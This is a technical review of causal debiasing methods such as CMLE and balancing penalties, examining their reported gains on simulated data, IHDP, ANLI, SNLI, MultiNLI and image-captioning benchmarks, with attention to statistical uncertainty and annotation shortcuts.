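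The outcome Y is a pair of numbers, each with noise of variance 1. Its expected value is the sum of a part that depends on the first five covariates and a part that depends on the label and covariates 6 to 9. Wang and colleagues trained simple feed-forward networks on 10,000 examples to predict Y from X and T, using squared error, and ran each method ten times.

They tested the networks on new data that followed the training rule, on the true outcomes that cases would have had under the labels they did not receive, and on three datasets with other assignment rules. The first dataset assigned labels at random, the second applied the training rule to covariates 6 to 10, and the third summed the terms that the first five covariates contribute to the outcome and applied the same thresholds to that sum. The table gives mean squared errors, with standard deviations over the ten runs.

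| Test data | Ordinary training | Implicit CMLE | Explicit CMLE | Explicit CMLE, judge trained on interventional data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rule | 3.63 ± 0.20 | 3.57 ± 0.17 | 3.45 ± 0.29 | 3.28 ± 0.27 |
| Counterfactual outcomes | 5.25 ± 0.40 | 5.11 ± 0.38 | 4.77 ± 0.38 | 4.61 ± 0.42 |
| Random labels | 4.52 ± 0.28 | 4.46 ± 0.37 | 4.31 ± 0.32 | 3.98 ± 0.36 |
| Training rule on covariates 6–10 | 7.25 ± 0.56 | 7.17 ± 0.56 | 6.94 ± 0.73 | 6.39 ± 0.68 |
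| Rule based on the outcome's own terms | 4.51 ± 0.33 | 4.35 ± 0.36 | 4.15 ± 0.40 | 3.91 ± 0.44 |

The data with random labels are the most relevant because they come from the interventional distribution, on which the CMLE objective is defined. Implicit CMLE's error on these data is 1 per cent lower than that of ordinary training, and Explicit CMLE's is 5 per cent lower. On the counterfactual outcomes, the reductions are 3 and 9 per cent. Part of every error comes from noise and is unavoidable, so the percentage reductions in avoidable error are slightly larger.

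The methods rank in the same order on all five datasets, but the same trained networks seem likely to have produced all five results, which would make this agreement weaker evidence. If the runs were independent, the difference between two counterfactual errors has a standard error of about 0.17. Explicit CMLE's gain of 0.48 is nearly three times that, while Implicit CMLE's gain of 0.14 could easily be chance. Implicit CMLE also gives more weight to rare labels than ordinary training does, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the balancing penalty caused it.

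Explicit CMLE also has a lower error on data that follow the training rule, although this difference is less certain. Shifting weight from common combinations of context and label to rare ones should, if anything, raise the error there, so some of the gain may come from the judge's extra training signal and have little to do with the link between X and T.

Every method does worst when the rule uses covariates 6 to 10, probably because of the scale of the outcome. One term in the outcome is e^(t + x), where t is the label and x is the seventh covariate. At x = 2, this term is about 20 for label 1 and 148 for label 3. The altered rule makes label 3 more likely when x is extreme, so very large outcomes become more common.

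### The cost of a biased judge

In the last column of the table, the judge learned from data with random labels. This version has no practical use, since anyone with such data could train the predictor on them directly. It measures how much Explicit CMLE loses when the judge learns from observational data instead. The loss is 0.33 on random labels, about twice the standard error, and 0.16 on counterfactual outcomes, which is within the noise.

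The simulation is hard for the ordinary judge because X determines T. A perfect judge trained on observational data would predict the label from the covariates and ignore Y. It would give any outcome generated for another label a probability of zero, however good the outcome was, so the generator would get no useful gradient. The ordinary judge can only have helped because it had not fully learned how X determines T and still relied partly on Y, so a more accurate judge might have helped less.

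### Favourable conditions and an untested classifier

Unconfoundedness holds by construction because the label is a fixed function of covariates that the networks receive as input. That function also leaves no overlap, so the networks have to extrapolate.

The outcome equation makes extrapolation unusually easy. The label's effect depends only on covariates 6 to 9, which do not influence the label in the training data, so every label appears with the full range of those covariates. The network only has to learn that the first five covariates contribute the same amount under every label. If the label's effect also depended on those five, the training data would contain no direct evidence about that effect in the missing combinations.

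The simulation also tests only the prediction of Y, whereas sentence inference requires a classifier that predicts T. Predicting T would have been a harder test here, because a classifier could achieve perfect accuracy on the training distribution from the first five covariates alone, but would then be right only one time in three with random labels. Neither reweighting nor subtracting log p(t | x) could correct this classifier, because p(t | x) is zero for two of the three labels in every context.

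### The balancing penalty on semi-simulated data

Shalit and colleagues tested the balancing penalty on data with real covariates and simulated outcomes. The covariates come from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment on whether specialist home visits improve children's later cognitive test scores. In 2011, Jennifer Hill removed a biased subset of the treated children to make the groups differ, leaving 139 treated children and 608 controls. Each child has 25 covariates describing the child and the mother.

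Averaged over 1,000 simulated sets of outcomes, the root mean squared error in the predicted effect for a new child was 0.95 without the penalty, 0.76 with the Wasserstein penalty and 0.78 with the MMD penalty. The 20 per cent reduction from the Wasserstein penalty is much larger than any reduction Implicit CMLE achieved in its own simulation. The penalty barely changed the error in the average effect, which was 0.28 without it and 0.27 with the Wasserstein version.

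The network's design may matter more than the penalty. An earlier balanced network had an error of 2.1 on the same task. It used a single output network for both treatments, as CMLE's text generator does for all labels. Shalit and colleagues' design, which uses a separate output network for each treatment, had an error of 0.95 without balancing, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

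The benefit of the penalty was hard to detect on real data. Shalit and colleagues combined LaLonde's job training experiment with 2,490 people from a survey, trained their model on both and evaluated it on the randomised part. They measured the unemployment rate that would result from giving job training only to people the model predicted would benefit. The rate for new cases was 21 per cent with or without the penalty. They suggest that the gain was small because the treatment groups in the randomised part are already alike.

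### Several treatments at once

*Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (Murakami, Hattori and Kubota, 2025) extends balancing to people who receive several treatments together, such as overlapping shop promotions. Three yes-or-no treatments give eight combinations, and the penalty averages the Wasserstein distance over all 28 pairs of combinations, whereas Implicit CMLE compares each label with all the others pooled. The network also learns a vector (a task embedding) for each combination. Combinations with similar effects get similar vectors, so the network can use what it learns from common combinations to predict the effects of rare ones.

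They simulated 100 datasets of 50,000 people each and measured the error in average effects. An interaction is the difference between a joint effect and the effect predicted from the effects of smaller combinations. The table averages their results over the three single treatments and over the three pairs.

| Network | Single effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
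| Neither addition | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Penalty only | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Task embedding only | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The embedding accounts for nearly all the improvement in the three-way interaction. Adding the penalty to it cuts the error in two-way interactions by about a third, which is too much to be chance with 100 datasets. But when Murakami and colleagues gave each combination its own output network, as in Shalit and colleagues' design, the penalty made almost no difference, with an error in the three-way interaction of 0.34 without it and 0.33 with it. They used a penalty weight of 1 for that design and 0.1 for their own network, so either the weight or the design could explain the different results.

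In a second simulation, the networks received 30 noisy proxies instead of the ten true confounders, so unconfoundedness was no longer guaranteed. The proposed method still had the lowest or joint lowest error on most measures, but its errors for single effects were 0.12 to 0.19, up from 0.08 to 0.10 in the first simulation. The simulations also differ in other settings, so hidden confounding may not explain the whole increase.

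Comparing every pair of treatment combinations is slow. Each training pass through the data took 15 seconds with three treatments and 2,230 seconds with ten. Ten treatments have 1,024 combinations, which form more than half a million pairs.

### When balancing does harm

*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* tests the same penalty on IHDP and on HC-MNIST, a semi-simulated dataset built from images of handwritten digits. In HC-MNIST, X is the 784 pixels of an image plus one yes-or-no variable. The table shows results for new cases with and without a Wasserstein penalty of weight 1. The ranges cover representations of different sizes. A wrong decision means treating someone who would do better untreated, or the reverse.

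| Dataset | Penalty | Error in individual effects | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | No | 0.61–0.62 | 2.9–3.3% |
| IHDP | Yes | 0.50 | 1.8–1.9% |
| HC-MNIST | No | 0.70–0.72 | 10.9–11.2% |
| HC-MNIST | Yes | 1.10–1.28 | 24.6–31.2% |

These errors include outcome noise, so even predicting the true effects exactly would give errors of 0.42 on IHDP and 0.51 on HC-MNIST. On HC-MNIST, a weak MMD penalty (weight 0.1) did little harm, with errors of 0.71 to 0.74.

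The equations for HC-MNIST show how much discarding a confounder could bias the estimated effect. For images where the summary of brightness and digit that drives the simulation is zero, the extra variable raises the probability of treatment from 38 to 82 per cent and lowers the expected outcome by 4. The treatment itself raises the outcome by 2. If a representation drops the extra variable, the apparent effect is about 0.17 instead of 2, because the treated group contains more people with the low outcome. As with age in the medical example, a strong balancing penalty pushes the network to discard the extra variable.

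Balancing can make an invertible network less accurate, even though such a network cannot lose the variable. Melnychuk and colleagues tested networks that are invertible by design on a simulation with two covariates, and the balancing penalty increased their errors. They attribute this to a conflict between two parts of the loss. The prediction loss spreads out contexts whose outcomes differ, while the penalty pulls together contexts with poor overlap. When these are the same contexts, the outcome becomes harder to learn.

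IHDP is a favourable case because overlap is poor but one of the two potential outcomes is a simple linear function of the covariates. Some penalty weights improved predictions there, but the best weight differed for each potential outcome and for the treatment effect. Melnychuk and colleagues consider the penalty impractical because its weight is so hard to tune.

Another of their experiments is less informative about balancing. On 77 semi-simulated datasets, they added a second stage that uses separately estimated treatment probabilities to correct a network's estimates. It improved balanced networks in 60 to 81 per cent of runs and unbalanced ones in 60 to 84 per cent, so the improvement does not show that balancing had caused the errors.

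*Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) and *Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time* (2024) leave balancing out for treatments that continue over time, because it is hard to ensure that a representation of a patient's whole history is invertible. Dennis Frauen and Stefan Feuerriegel co-wrote both papers and the two that report harm, so most of this criticism comes from one group. Murakami and colleagues, who recommend balancing, found that a small positive weight on it gave the lowest errors and a weight of 10 made the estimates worse.

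## Benchmark experiments on sentence inference and image captions

Wang and colleagues also tested CMLE on two real tasks, sentence inference and image captions. The true potential outcomes aren't available for these tasks, so the evidence consists of benchmark scores and crowd workers' judgements.

### The inference experiment

The training data were MultiNLI and SNLI, an older corpus with 550,152 training pairs whose premises are photo captions. Wang and colleagues trained three BART generators, one each with ordinary maximum likelihood, Implicit CMLE and Explicit CMLE. They filtered each generator's output, added it to the original training data, and trained a separate RoBERTa classifier on each enlarged dataset. The dataset from the ordinary generator, called "plain augmentation" below, controls for the effect of extra generated data. They trained a fourth classifier on the original data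 alone.

They tested the classifiers on unfamiliar data from ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected in three rounds and described in *Adversarial NLI*. Crowd workers saw a short passage and a label, and wrote hypotheses until a trained model mislabeled one or they ran out of tries. The trained model was BERT, a language model from 2018, in the first round, and groups of RoBERTa models were used in the other two. Other people then checked that the intended label was right. The test set contains only confirmed model errors, 1,000 from each of the first two rounds and 1,200 from the third, and the three labels are equally common.

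The table gives accuracy in per cent. MultiNLI has two scores, one for genres in its training data and one for genres outside it.

| Training data for RoBERTa | ANLI overall | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 31.3 | 47.3 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 90.6 / 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Plain augmentation | 30.8 | 47.2 | 25.4 | 21.7 | 90.4 / 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Implicit CMLE | 32.2 | 47.0 | 27.1 | 24.0 | 90.4 / 90.5 | 92.4 |
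| Explicit CMLE | 32.2 | 47.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 90.5 / 90.5 | 92.4 |

Wang and colleagues report a 2.9 per cent relative improvement on ANLI, which is an absolute gain of 0.9 points, or about 26 more correct answers out of 3,200.

A score near 32 per cent on 3,200 items has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two classifiers can be estimated more precisely, because both were tested on the same items. If exactly one classifier was right on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points; on a fifth, it would be about 0.8. The gain is therefore between one and two standard errors. These standard errors account only for the choice of test items. Fine-tuning the same network again with a different random seed also changes the score, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They copied their settings from Nie and colleagues, who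 had trained RoBERTa on the same two corpora. Its scores in the three rounds were then 47.6, 25.4 and 22.1, the second of which differs by 0.7 points from the corresponding score in the table.

CMLE gains 1.4 points over plain augmentation, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the filter rejected more hypotheses from the ordinary generator than from the CMLE generators, so the enlarged datasets differed in size. If the pass rates that Wang and colleagues measured hold for the whole training set, about 1.24 million generated hypotheses passed the filter under plain augmentation, 1.56 million under Implicit CMLE and 1.72 million under Explicit CMLE.

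Adding more ordinary data can have a larger effect. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence, their RoBERTa model's accuracy on ANLI rose from 31.1 to 32.8 per cent. All of that gain came in the first round, where accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.0 per cent.

### Scores below chance

Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent on ANLI, more than any of the four classifiers. This is because rounds 2 and 3 of the test set, collected by Nie and colleagues, contain only examples that fooled RoBERTa models, so another RoBERTa with similar training makes many of the same mistakes. Such a model can score higher on these rounds just by making different mistakes. Using the ordinary classifier for round 1 and random guessing for rounds 2 and 3 would give a score of about 37.7 per cent, well above CMLE.

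BERT illustrates the effect. After training on the same two corpora, it scored about four points lower than RoBERTa on MultiNLI but higher on rounds 2 and 3, with 28.9 and 28.8 per cent against RoBERTa's 25.4 and 22.1. These higher scores do not show that BERT was the better reasoner.

CMLE's largest gains are in these same two rounds. Implicit CMLE gained 1.0 point in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3, but lost 0.3 in round 1. Explicit CMLE gained 0.7 points in round 2, 1.3 in round 3 and 0.4 in round 1. Plain augmentation made the classifier slightly worse, so retraining on generated text does not automatically raise these scores. Still, a small rise in this range is weak evidence of better inference.

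The comparison is no more useful for detecting reliance on the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues trained and tested a RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, and it scored 33.1, 29.4 and 32.2 per cent in the three rounds. Its overall score of about 31.6 per cent was slightly higher than that of the ordinary classifier, which read both sentences.

ANLI also differs from the training corpora in ways that CMLE's theory doesn't cover. The theory keeps p(y | x, t) fixed and lets only the link between X and T change. In ANLI the premises are longer, and people wrote the hypotheses to mislead a model. Nie and colleagues examined 500 development examples from each round and found that 27 per cent involved numbers or quantities and 58 per cent required outside facts or further reasoning. A method that did well on such examples would be useful, but this would not confirm that it did well because of the causal correction.

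### Do the generated hypotheses fit their labels?

Wang and colleagues also measured the percentage of hypotheses generated by BART that had the requested label. They used NLI-RoBERTa, the ordinary classifier, to classify the hypotheses automatically, and crowd workers judged those for 200 premises.

| Generator | SNLI: machine | SNLI: people | MultiNLI: machine | MultiNLI: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
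| Ordinary training | 65.5 | 46.8 | 66.0 | 48.3 |
| Implicit CMLE | 88.5 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 57.7 |
| Explicit CMLE | 95.2 | 70.8 | 85.8 | 62.4 |

NLI-RoBERTa was also used to evaluate Explicit CMLE during training, so the machine figures are not an independent check on that method. The human figures are independent, and they are lower in every case. Human agreement with the intended label was 17 to 19 points below the machine's for the ordinary generator and Implicit CMLE, and 23 to 24 points below for Explicit CMLE. The extra five or six points would be expected if BART had partly learned to write sentences that get the intended label from NLI-RoBERTa but not from people. On SNLI, Explicit CMLE leads Implicit CMLE by 6.7 points in the machine evaluation but by only 1.2 in the human one.

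The improvement over ordinary training also appears in the human evaluation, which is the best evidence for CMLE in the inference experiment. If each figure rests on about 200 judgements, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so the gains of 23 and 24 points on SNLI are far larger than chance would explain. On MultiNLI, the 14-point gain from Explicit CMLE is also clear, but the 9-point gain from Implicit CMLE is less certain.

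The gain in consistency is evidence that BART follows the label better, but not necessarily that CMLE removed any confounding. People judged the ordinary generator consistent only 47 per cent of the time, where chance is 33 per cent, so it made little use of its label. This fits the worry that a single special token for the label can lose its influence. Explicit CMLE rewards hypotheses that match the label, so its gain is unsurprising. Implicit CMLE has no such reward. Its penalty may make the representations of all premises more similar, so that BART depends more on the label token, but no experiment has tested this.

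Even the better generators fall well short of human writers. When Williams and colleagues asked workers to relabel MultiNLI pairs, an individual worker agreed with the writer's label about 85 per cent of the time. They quote a similar figure for SNLI from its creators. The filter closes only part of the gap. Even if it accepted every hypothesis whose label people would endorse, people would still dispute 21 to 29 per cent of those it let through, depending on the generator and the corpus. The new classifiers learned from more generated examples than human-written ones, so this is considerable label noise.

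### Little confounding to remove

In the raw MultiNLI corpus, the premise X does not predict the label T, because each premise has one hypothesis per label. SNLI has the same design. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had about 2,500 workers read captions without the photographs and write a hypothesis for each label, "forcing the data to be balanced among these classes".

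Later steps changed this balance very little. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about 57,000 SNLI pairs, including all 20,000 in the development and test sets. The majority rejected the author's label in 6.8 per cent of cases, and in 2.0 per cent no label won a majority. About 37,000 of these pairs are in the training set, so roughly 3,300 training pairs, or 0.6 per cent of the training set, changed or lost their label. In MultiNLI, workers relabelled only the development and test pairs. The number of training pairs is not a multiple of three, so at least one premise lacks a hypothesis, but nothing suggests that this is common.

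Because p(t | x) is so close to one third, the observational and interventional distributions are almost the same, and so are their best classifiers. The generated data preserve this balance, since a premise with three human hypotheses, one per label, gains two more per label. Only the filter can upset this balance, by rejecting one label more often than another for certain premises. Wang and colleagues suggest that their gains were small because two generated examples for each recorded one cannot perfectly simulate the interventional distribution. However, premise and label were already almost independent in the corpora, so no generated examples were needed to remove a link between them.

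The steady scores on SNLI and MultiNLI fit this account. In the worked example with contexts a and b, removing a strong shortcut lowered the score by 20 points on data like the training data. Here CMLE lowered scores by at most 0.2 points, as one would expect if there were no such shortcut to remove. Training a classifier on premises alone would have tested the link directly, but Wang and colleagues report no such classifier. Memorising premises could not have helped at test time, because neither corpus repeats a premise across its training and test sets.

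### Shortcuts in the hypothesis

The best-documented shortcuts in these corpora let a classifier predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It was right on 67.0 per cent of SNLI and on 53.9 and 52.3 per cent of the two MultiNLI test sets, whereas always choosing the most common label gives about 35 per cent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found the same weakness in six of ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. A stronger network, the hypothesis-only RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained, reached 71.8 per cent on SNLI and 62.0 per cent on MultiNLI.

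Gururangan and colleagues trace these cues to habits that let workers write quickly:

- For an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog", or an exact number with "some" or "at least".
- For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the premise did not mention.
- For a contradiction, they used negation, or an activity such as sleeping that rules out most others.

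The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some of the annotators' habits may come from their instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are typical of entailments in the corpus.

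All of this is part of p(y | x, t), which CMLE leaves unchanged. A BART model that has learned this factor well reproduces the habits in the hypotheses it generates. Explicit CMLE could exaggerate them, since an obvious negation is an easy way to pass the judge's check. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on the generated text would have shown whether the habits are there, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. They cite the study by Poliak and colleagues as proof of spurious correlations in NLI, so their main evidence for the problem concerns a shortcut that their method doesn't remove.

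Gururangan and colleagues called a test example hard if their hypothesis-only classifier got it wrong. DIIN, the best of three NLI models they tried, scored 86.5 per cent on the full SNLI test set and 72.7 per cent on the hard part. On MultiNLI's matching genres, its score fell from 77.0 to 64.1 per cent. Part of that drop comes from the selection, which keeps the examples whose cues point to the wrong label, so it is hard to say exactly how much such cues matter. Deleting the easy examples from the training set would not solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead. This would mean balancing T for each kind of hypothesis, whereas CMLE balances it for each premise.

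ANLI reduces these cues but does not remove them. When Nie and colleagues included ANLI's data in training, a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 per cent on the three rounds. A model given the premise as well scored only 2.6 points higher on the second round and 1.6 points higher on the third.

ANLI also offers a rare way to examine the annotator as a hidden confounder, because part of its test set comes from workers who wrote none of the training data. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.4 per cent on that part and 31.1 per cent on the whole test set. After training on ANLI as well, it scored 49.7 per cent on that part and 53.7 per cent on the whole. Nie and colleagues consider such differences negligible, but this four-point gap is more than four times CMLE's gain and is what one would expect if the model had learned some workers' individual habits.

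### Image captions

Captioning models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that mentions a toilet whenever the image shows a bathroom. X is the image, Y is the caption, and T indicates whether the caption is true or hallucinated. The true captions were written by people and come from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. To make false captions, Wang and colleagues hid one object word in a human caption and used BERT to fill the gap with a different word. This produced 648,550 false captions for 93,004 training images.

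Here X predicts T only because of how the dataset was built. Of the 113,287 training images, about 18 per cent have no false caption, while the rest each have about seven false captions and five true ones. Overlap fails for the 18 per cent because their T is always "true".

The link between bathrooms and toilets is of a different kind, since it connects the scene to the words of the caption. A good captioning model has to learn p(y | x, t) for true captions, which is already the goal of ordinary training on the human captions alone. Apart from the effects of finite data and limited capacity, CMLE can therefore help only through the contrast between true and false captions.

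In the table, a caption counts as hallucinated if it names an object missing from the image's annotations. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions. The last two columns come from crowd workers, who picked the best of four captions and said whether each was accurate. In 6.7 per cent of cases, no caption won.

| Training | Hallucinated captions | CIDEr | Chosen as best | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
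| Ordinary, human captions only | 7.3% | 106.7 | 17.4% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary, with false captions added | 8.0% | 102.1 | 12.6% | 54.3% |
| Implicit CMLE | 6.8% | 105.2 | 30.6% | 66.9% |
| Explicit CMLE | 7.0% | 105.5 | 32.7% | 69.1% |

On the automatic measure, Implicit CMLE beats ordinary training on human captions by half a point, or about 25 of the 5,000 test images. Each rate has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, so chance could explain the difference. Adding the false captions hurt ordinary training on every measure. CMLE reversed this loss, but its captions were slightly less similar to human captions than the simplest baseline's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model failed to learn how T affects the caption and so confused true captions with false ones. BART followed its label poorly in the inference experiment, which suggests a similar failure.

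The human judgements favour CMLE more strongly. For each of 150 images, seven workers judged the captions and a majority vote decided the winner. Explicit CMLE won on about 49 images and ordinary training on human captions won on about 26, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. However, Wang and colleagues chose images for which all four models produced different captions, so the results overstate how often a user would notice an improvement.

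People judged only 54 to 69 per cent of the captions accurate, although by the automatic measure at least 92 per cent were free of hallucinated objects. The measure checks only whether the named objects are present. In a sample from the study, one caption describes a dog lying down in a pool, and another for the same image describes a brown dog standing outside it. Both could pass because both name a dog and a pool, but at least one must be wrong. Some of CMLE's advantage may be in getting such details right. The choice of images may also have lowered the accuracy figures.

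### Counterfactual examples written by people

Before CMLE, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit existing examples to change their labels (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019). According to *PairCFR* (2024), which reuses the data, the SNLI part has 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones. Each original has four edited versions because workers changed it to fit each of the two other labels, once by revising the premise and once by revising the hypothesis.

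Revising the hypothesis is close to what CMLE's generator does, since the premise stays the same while the label and hypothesis change. Revising the premise pairs the same hypothesis with a different label, so the hypothesis alone no longer gives the answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on different mixtures.

| Training data | Original test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
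|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The column for revised premises is the hardest for a classifier that relies on the hypothesis. Training on revised hypotheses gave 47.4 per cent there, hardly better than the 44.6 from 8,300 ordinary examples, whereas training on revised premises gave 66.3. Human-written counterfactual hypotheses, which should be better than BART's, thus did little to stop the classifier relying on the hypothesis, and revised premises did much more. Kaushik and colleagues also trained a hypothesis-only network, which reached 69 per cent on the SNLI test set after training on ordinary SNLI data and 44 after training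 on the combined originals and revisions.

In the same table, with 8,300 training examples in total, training on revisions as well as ordinary pairs raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points but lowered it on ordinary pairs by four. Since the same process produced the training and test revisions, the gain may reflect familiarity with that style of editing. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested models on data from other sources. Models trained on the augmented SNLI set generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and were less robust on some challenge examples. The inference experiment with CMLE lacks a similar control, which would replace the generated hypotheses with an equal number of new human-written ones.

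### Counterfactual examples written by machines

Other methods avoid human editing, and they use the word "counterfactual" in different ways. In *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) mix the network's internal representations of two examples instead of writing new sentences. They search for the smallest mixture that changes the predicted label of the original example, then use the ratio of the network's confidence on the original to its confidence on the mixture to set the original's weight in training. They report higher test accuracy on several language tasks, especially with small training sets. However, they choose the second example at random, and the procedure does not ensure that the mixtures follow p(y | x, t) or that X stops predicting T.

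In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for the image regions whose removal would push a classifier towards a competing class. They cover those regions with neutral filling and train on the altered image with its original label, so that the network learns to use the remaining evidence. A classifier that recognises a swan only by its head, for example, has to learn the neck and wings as well. With CLIP, a model trained on images and text, they report gains of 5.7 points on ImageNet-1k and 18.0 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. These gains are much larger than CMLE's on ANLI. The method makes no assumption about how the labels arose, and because it never changes the label, it doesn't generate the missing potential outcomes that CMLE needs.

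Large language models have made counterfactual text easy to produce, but studies from 2026 find that its benefit depends on the task and on quality control. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about particular features of a product or service. Training on the original data gave 87.2 per cent on the standard test and 62.8 on counterfactual pairs. Adding counterfactuals from a simple prompt raised the score on counterfactual pairs to 68.7. The paper's full method, which also validates the generated examples, raised it to 74.6, twice the gain from the simple prompt, and the standard score rose to 88.4.

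Results for sentence inference are less encouraging. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used a language model to write counterfactuals in several languages, retrained classifiers with them, and tested the classifiers on human-written counterfactuals. Robustness generally improved for SIB200, a topic classification dataset. For XNLI, a multilingual version of MultiNLI, the added examples consistently made the English classifier less robust, although training on counterfactuals in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The English result agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for human edits six years earlier.

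### Where scores on ANLI stand now

Newer models score well above CMLE's 32.2 per cent on ANLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tested eight large language models without training them on the task. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.9 per cent on a subset of the test set. Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2, GPT-4o 71.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7. The small model OLMo 3 7B had the lowest score, 51.4, which is 19 points above CMLE's. For comparison, a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI scored 56.1.

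The models may have seen some of this material in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public training data from the OLMo family and found the passages for more than 70 per cent of the examples in the first two rounds. They found only 1 to 4 per cent of the longer hypotheses, so the complete examples were mostly absent.

The shortcuts in MultiNLI still matter, even though models now score higher. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns from both sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. RoBERTa kept 72 per cent on MultiNLI and 24 per cent on ANLI. The seven language models that answer directly kept 36 to 70 per cent on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Grok 4.7 was the exception, keeping 43 per cent on MultiNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI.

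Models that had memorised test items could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also built 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples (50 to 75 per cent) than on those written to avoid cues (37 to 57 per cent). With everything except nouns and verbs removed, including words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their advantage on the examples written to avoid cues. A single volunteer checked most of the examples, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but within each test the difference was in the same direction for every model.

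With every word in place, the eight models still labelled 93 to 98 per cent of the cue-free examples correctly, so the cues were not necessary for a correct answer. A model can solve much of MultiNLI with either the cues or the inference, so a high score cannot show which it used.

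## Experiments that change the link between label and background at test time

If most training photographs of gulls show water, a classifier can learn to recognise gulls by the water and then mislabel a gull on a lawn. Researchers can check for this shortcut with test sets in which the link between bird and background is weaker, absent or reversed, while the birds and landscapes stay the same. This is a cleaner test of the idea behind CMLE than ANLI, where much else about the text also changed.

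Let X be the background, T the kind of bird and Y the whole image. X and T both cause Y, and X predicts T, so the causal graph has the same shape as CMLE's. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that X and T share a hidden common cause, such as the place where someone took the photographs, with no arrow from X to T. This difference doesn't matter as long as the hidden cause affects the image only through X and T, because p(y | x, t) then stays the same when labels are random. It does matter that the background label exists only for the training images, so the classifier has only Y at test time.

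Makar and colleagues look for a classifier whose expected loss stays the same however X and T are linked. They hold p(t) and p(y | x, t) fixed and let p(x | t) vary. They also assume that the label affects the image only through a part of it, Y*, that the background does not influence and the image determines exactly. For a bird photograph, Y* would be the bird. When X and T are independent, the best classifier uses only Y*, since the other pixels add no information about T once Y* is known. The distribution of Y* given T does not depend on the background, so this classifier has the same expected loss under every link.

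### Why the weights and the penalty need each other

To imitate data in which X and T are independent, Makar and colleagues give each training image the weight

w(t, x) = p(t) · p(x) / p(t, x).

This equals p(t) / p(t | x), the weight that Puli and colleagues use. With two labels and two backgrounds, counting the examples in each combination is enough to estimate it.

They then add a balancing penalty. The network computes a representation Φ(Y) of the image and predicts the label from it. Training minimises

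Σ_i w_i · [ −log p_θ(t_i | Φ(y_i)) ] + α · MMD²,

where the MMD compares the weighted distributions of Φ(Y) on the two backgrounds. Like the Wasserstein distance, it is an integral probability metric, but it uses a different class of functions. In practice one measures the similarity of two representations with a Gaussian function of the distance between them. The squared MMD is the average similarity of pairs within one background, plus the same average for the other background, minus twice the average similarity of pairs across backgrounds.

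Implicit CMLE compares representations of X across labels, whereas this penalty compares representations of Y across backgrounds. The penalty is meant to remove information about X, so Φ need not be invertible, although losing that information is a danger for Implicit CMLE.

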